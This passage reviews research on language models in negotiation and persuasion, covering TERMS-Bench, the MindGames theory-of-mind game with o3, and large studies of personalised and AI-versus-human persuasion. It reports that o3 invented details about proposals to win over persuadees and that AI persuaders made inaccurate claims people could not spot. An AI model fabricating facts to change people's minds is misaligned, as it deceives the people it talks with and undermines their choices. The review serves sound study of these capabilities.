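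Knowing those rules helps, but knowing the reservation value helps much more. In a separate test without messages, GPT-5 won 0.558 of the surplus with no extra information and 0.636 when it knew the simulator's rules and the counterpart's general behaviour, urgency and stance. Zhang and colleagues report that this gain was 19% of the improvement from revealing everything, which implies that GPT-5 won about 0.97 once it also knew the reservation value. A strong model can evidently use a known limit, since it only has to offer slightly more than the counterpart's minimum. When it has only a range of possible limits, it must weigh a better price against the risk of refusal, as A had to do with the extra package of water.

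### When more evidence makes things worse

Surprisingly, the stronger models' beliefs did not improve over ten rounds, and some got worse. This may be partly a selection effect, because easy negotiations end early and leave the difficult ones in the later averages.

All 13 models also won less when the counterpart's tone gave reliable clues about its stance than when its tone was neutral. The loss ranged from 0.009 of the surplus for GPT-5.4 to 0.072 for GPT-5.5, and was statistically clear for nine models. In completed deals, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each won 0.04 more of the surplus when the messages were removed altogether. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages lead models to concede too much and that pressure makes them erratic.

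This gives some support to the accommodation reading of the car sale, but it doesn't fit the idea that models are especially weak as sellers. In TERMS-Bench, 12 of the 13 models won a larger share of the surplus in completed deals as sellers than as buyers. The games differ in many ways, and a seller negotiating only over price can't give away the warranty or interior. Even so, the car experiment shouldn't be taken as evidence that language models generally sell badly.

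The benchmark's ranking of models stayed fairly similar with more realistic prices. When Zhang and colleagues retested 11 models using the price histories of 831 Amazon products, the rank correlation with the original results was 0.90. The counterpart still followed the same artificial rules, so this doesn't show that the results would hold with human counterparts.

### Finding the fault in an agent

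These experiments suggest a way to diagnose an agent that understands its counterpart but gets poor deals, or seems to.

1. Score its beliefs during its own negotiations, and compare them with a uniform guess. Score each part separately, because a good estimate of the counterpart's limit can hide a useless estimate of its stance.
2. Supply the true belief and repeat the same negotiations. In the campsite game, this means giving the agent the counterpart's real priority order. In a simulator, supply the correct posterior first and then the true type, since no real negotiator would know the type for certain. Supply a false belief as well, to check that the agent responds to what it is given.
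3. Check the move. List the possible deals, calculate what each is worth to the agent and probably worth to the counterpart, and see whether the agent chose a good one.

| Result | Probable fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The true belief leads to better deals | Inference | More questions, or a better-trained estimator |
| True and false beliefs lead to the same moves | The belief doesn't affect the move | A separate routine that computes the move from the belief |
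| The moves change but the agent gains nothing | Choice of offers | Scoring complete packages before making a concession |
| Only the exact reservation value helps | Missing information, or poor handling of risk | Offers that test the limit, and a calculation of the chance of refusal |
| Even the exact type doesn't help | General bargaining ability | A stronger model, or a simple fixed rule |

Cui and Lin's student belongs in the second row, the informed Qwen seller in the third, Claude Opus 4.7 in the fourth, and GPT-4o-mini in the last.

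The comparisons need more negotiations than most studies run. Reliably detecting a change of 0.04 would take roughly 280 completed deals in each condition if scores varied as much as the Qwen sellers' and cases were drawn independently for each condition. Using the same cases in every condition, as Zhang and colleagues do, should reduce that number, because some of the variation comes from how favourable each case is.

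## Persuading without a model of the persuadee

The informed car sellers in the last section gained little from knowing what the buyer wanted. A persuader can also change people's minds without finding out what they believe or care about. Some arguments work on almost anyone, so a successful conversation is weak evidence that the persuader understood the persuadee.

A game can test whether a persuader understands the other person only if the persuader can rarely win without that understanding. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) presents such a game, called MindGames. Unlike the question-and-answer benchmarks described earlier, it tests planning with theory of mind, which means choosing what to say by predicting how it would change the other person's beliefs and therefore their behaviour.

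### How the game works

A persuader and a persuadee discuss three policy proposals by text. Each proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on three attributes, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the persuadee knows only five. The persuadee likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute. Of the effects the persuadee knows about, a proposal gains a point for each welcome one and loses a point for each unwelcome one. The persuadee prefers the proposal with the highest score.

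In an example from the second MindGames paper, which Moore and colleagues published in February 2026, the persuader wants proposal A and the persuadee likes all three attributes. The persuadee doesn't know that A would speed up development, that B would increase both speed and trust, or that C would reduce safety. Suppose the five effects it knows add up to 0 points for A, 0 for B and 1 for C.

| What the persuadee has learned | A | B | C | Choice |
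|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A increases speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| C also decreases safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| B also increases speed and trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

In the second row, A and C tie, and the rational persuadee keeps its earlier favourite, so the persuader must criticise C as well as praise A. But if the persuader also describes B's advantages, the persuadee chooses B. Every game has this structure, so a persuader who recites all nine effects always loses.

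In some games, the persuader can see the persuadee's values and knowledge, but in the others it has to ask about them or infer them. Guessing is risky because a persuadee who dislikes fast development would see A's speed as a drawback.

Of the nine effects, the persuader has to reveal two and withhold two, and the other five make no difference. A persuader who reveals n effects at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

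P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful effects, and the bracket is the chance of mentioning both useful ones if the harmful ones are avoided. The probability of doing both peaks at 7.5%, with six random disclosures.

### Three kinds of persuadee

Moore and colleagues tested o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, on three kinds of persuadee.

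In the first experiment, the persuadee was a bot that answered questions truthfully, accepted every effect it was told about, ignored all other arguments and gave no information unless asked. o3 played about 200 games in each condition. The human results come from the 2025 study, in which 124 people played 401 games.

In the second experiment, which had 152 participants, people played the persuadee using values the researchers had assigned. In the third, which had 79 participants, persuadees used their own values, which they had reported in a survey. Persuadees in both experiments made a first choice before the conversation, and the researchers excluded games in which that choice didn't fit the persuadee's values. This removed 182 of the 366 completed games in the second experiment and 224 of the 370 in the third.

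The table shows how often the persuadee ended up choosing the persuader's proposal. It also gives the average number of questions per game about the persuadee's knowledge or values, and the average number of effects revealed per game.

| Persuadee | Persuadee's values | People's success | o3's success | People's questions, disclosures | o3's questions, disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 29% | 6% | 6.1, 2.5 | 4.7, 5.3 |
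| Bot | Shown | 22% | 65% | 3.4, 2.4 | 3.3, 4.0 |
| Person, assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% | 1.6, 1.9 | 0.4, 4.4 |
| Person, assigned values | Shown | 35% | 66% | 1.4, 1.7 | 2.2, 3.7 |
| Person, own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% | 1.3, 2.6 | 0.6, 5.1 |
| Person, own values | Shown | 54% | 94% | 1.3, 1.8 | 1.1, 4.9 |

Against the bot, o3 did very well when it could see the bot's values and no better than chance when it couldn't. Its 6% with the values hidden is close to the roughly 7% that a persuader would get by revealing five effects at random. In the 2025 study, an earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, had similarly won 78% of games when it could see the values but had not done significantly better than chance when it couldn't.

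In one of its published failures, o3 opened by praising proposal A for increasing both development speed and public trust, and criticising the other two proposals. It didn't ask about the bot's preferences on speed and trust until its fourth message, when it learned that the bot disliked both. It later claimed that A's effect on safety was about three times as large as the others, although effects in this game have no sizes.

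People asked more and revealed less, but most of them weren't good at the game either. Some won every game they played and others never won. Seeing the bot's values didn't help players. They may have found the task confusing because they had to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information.

### How o3 persuaded people

With human persuadees, o3 had a higher success rate than human persuaders in all four conditions. The difference was significant only when the values were visible, and the most striking result, 94%, comes from just 18 games. Even so, o3 persuaded about half of the role-players whose values it couldn't see, while asking them less than one question every two games.

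It rarely did this by revealing the right effects. Moore and colleagues calculated that, after the same conversations with role-players whose values were hidden, the bot would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2% of games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person.

Part of the difference comes from how people treat ties. The bot keeps its first favourite, but a person who finds two proposals equally good may go along with the persuader. Role-players chose the same proposal as the bot would have in 61% of games, and in another 20% they chose a different one that looked equally good on the information they had. In the remaining 19%, their choice was better for them than the bot's, judged on all nine effects. They almost never did worse than the bot, so o3 wasn't simply exploiting poor reasoning.

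However, persuadees rarely found the proposal that was best for them. By design, this was a third proposal that the persuader didn't want. Role-players could earn $1 in every game for choosing it, but their average bonus was 9 cents.

o3 also made things up. In one conversation about ocean energy, a persuadee asked how proposal B would strengthen marine ecosystems. o3 replied that the turbines were slow, that their frames would act as artificial reefs, and that 2% of revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. The game contained none of these details. The persuadee asked several more questions, received more invented answers and chose B.

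Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding the conversation with information, but their additional analysis gives this little support. The number of effects a persuader revealed had no clear relation to success, and in the role-play experiment, longer messages were associated with less success after controlling for who was persuading. However, the analysis would not have counted o3's invented details as disclosures, so it may have missed much of what persuaded people.

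Knowing what the persuadee valued did not reliably help either. Showing human persuaders the values made no clear difference in any experiment. It didn't significantly help o3 with role-players. When persuadees held their own values, o3 appeared to benefit (94% with the values shown, 43% without), but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers included the games they had excluded. With so few games, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

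### Why o3 failed against the bot

Moore and colleagues favour the explanation that o3 has no causal model of the persuadee. On this view, people understand that beliefs and desires produce choices, so they ask about them to plan how to change a choice, while o3 relies on associations between situations and messages that tend to work. Their evidence is that people asked far more questions when the bot's values were hidden, whereas o3 behaved similarly whether or not it could see them. But o3 won 65% of games when it could see the values, and winning required working out how particular facts would change the bot's choice. The researchers answer that o3 could do this by matching facts to preferences, without understanding why the match matters.

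A second explanation is weak planning. When the other party's values are hidden, a persuader has to ask about them before choosing what to reveal. In the 2025 study, o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 effects in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. People's success rate rose from zero after one message to 29% after eight, while the models did about as well with one message as with eight.

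Two changes to the task helped o1-preview a great deal. It won 60% of hidden-value games after seeing an example of a successful game, and 80% when it had to choose explicitly between asking and revealing on each turn. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the improvement is too large to be chance. Telling the models that they might want to ask questions did not improve their results. Models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o, asked more questions in the altered versions but didn't win more often, so they apparently couldn't use the answers.

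The third possibility is that ordinary conversation works badly with this bot. People usually volunteer what they want, and language models learn from text in which people cooperate, so a model may wait for hints that the bot never gives. The bot also misses some disclosures. GPT-4o judged whether each message contained one, and in a check of 74 messages it missed 8 of the 34 that did. Both problems affected human persuaders too, so they can't easily explain why people did so much better than o3, unless people were quicker to notice that the bot had to be asked directly.

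Poor planning seems the best explanation of the three. Changing the format of o1-preview's turns raised its success rate to 80%, which should not have happened if the model had been unable to represent what the bot wanted. But nobody has published the same test for o3, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't identify a single cause. The experiment does show that o3 failed to gather information it needed and could have used.

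That conclusion may not apply to newer models. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would create a particular belief in someone. GPT-5 did significantly better than people, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as people, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse. However, these models also date from 2025, and planning actions is different from asking questions in a conversation. Researchers would have to repeat MindGames with current models to learn whether those models still argue before asking questions.

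### Personal details supplied in advance

If a persuader doesn't ask about the persuadee, someone else can supply the information. Two large studies of this approach seem to disagree about how much it helps.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans were each assigned a side of an issue and debated it with either GPT-4 or another person between December 2023 and April 2024. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these details raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who didn't have them. This means that when the two differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Human opponents who received the details did no better than those who didn't.

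The 81.2% combines the effects of replacing a person with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 the personal details, but other researchers sometimes misreport it as the benefit of personalisation, for example in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). GPT-4 without the details raised the odds by 21.9%, so adding the details raised them by about a further 49% (1.812/1.219). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally called this difference significant, but their *Author Correction* of September 2026 changed the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07. They now say the comparison can't establish whether personalisation helped.

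Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the benefit much more precisely. They had 19 language models discuss political issues with 76,977 people in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025.

| | Salvi and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Details supplied | Six, mostly demographic | Starting opinion and the reasons for it, plus nine personal details in later experiments |
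| Conversation | Three short debate stages | Seven turns on average |
| Gain from personalisation | 49% higher odds | 0.43 points on a 100-point scale |
| 95% confidence interval | 3% lower to 128% higher | 0.22 to 0.64 points |

The UK study tested three ways of personalising the models: putting the details in the prompt, training on personalised conversations, and using a second model to choose the most promising reply based on the details. No method added more than one point. An average conversation moved people's opinions by 9.4 points, and the typical gain from personalisation was about a twentieth of that.

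The two results may not conflict, because the first is so uncertain that the true effect could be close to zero. If the difference is real, the design of the conversations could explain it. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each debate stage, so choosing the right point mattered more than it would in a longer discussion. Participants in those debates were also randomly assigned a side to defend, so their replies revealed little about their own views. In the UK study, people discussed their own opinions, so even a model without the details could learn what concerned them as they talked.

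An appeal based on wrong details about its reader can be less effective than a general one. In two experiments on charitable giving, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that messages aimed at the wrong kind of person consistently raised the least money. Correctly targeted messages beat general ones only in the experiment where the human writers addressed people from their own demographic group.

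### Learning about the persuadee during the conversation

Supplying a person's age and politics is different from discovering that they are worried about reaching their children. Earlier sections showed that personal details predict people's concerns poorly, so listening may still be useful even though supplying those details has only a small benefit.

The UK study also tested instructions to draw out the person's views before arguing, a technique that political campaigners call deep canvassing. Models given these instructions were less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which added 2.3 points. However, conversations could last no more than ten turns, so a model that spent its early turns asking questions had less room for arguments. The result shows that deep canvassing was a poor use of the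 limited turns, but it doesn't measure the value of what the models learned.

However, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written in advance, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. This could be because the models responded to people's concerns, or because a conversation contains more information. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare a persuader that responds to each person with one that makes the same number of points in a fixed order.

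### Saying more instead of choosing better

Strong evidence supports the role of quantity in persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI persuaders, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with several groups of people. The AI moved opinions 4.1 points further than the strongest human group, elite competitive debaters, even though they had practised against it.

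The AI also wrote far more, averaging 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters in the first round of the study. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limit reduced its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

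Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why making more claims may be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A persuader who makes more claims is also more likely to hit on the one that matters to a particular person. If this last reason is right, a large supply of arguments partly replaces a partner model, because the persuader doesn't need to know in advance which argument will work. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

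Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants largely couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, the other person's values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. Since persuaders chose their own approach, this doesn't show how listening would affect a given persuader's success. Participants' ratings of how well the AI understood them don't prove that it did, because limiting how much it wrote and how fast lowered those ratings by 6.8 points out of 100.

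In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers told the model to use the same strategy with everybody, which was to explain what a donation would achieve. Compared with a conversation about something else, the model raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. The model did better without using a different strategy for each donor, but it could adapt its facts to each person's replies, so the experiment doesn't rule out some tailoring.
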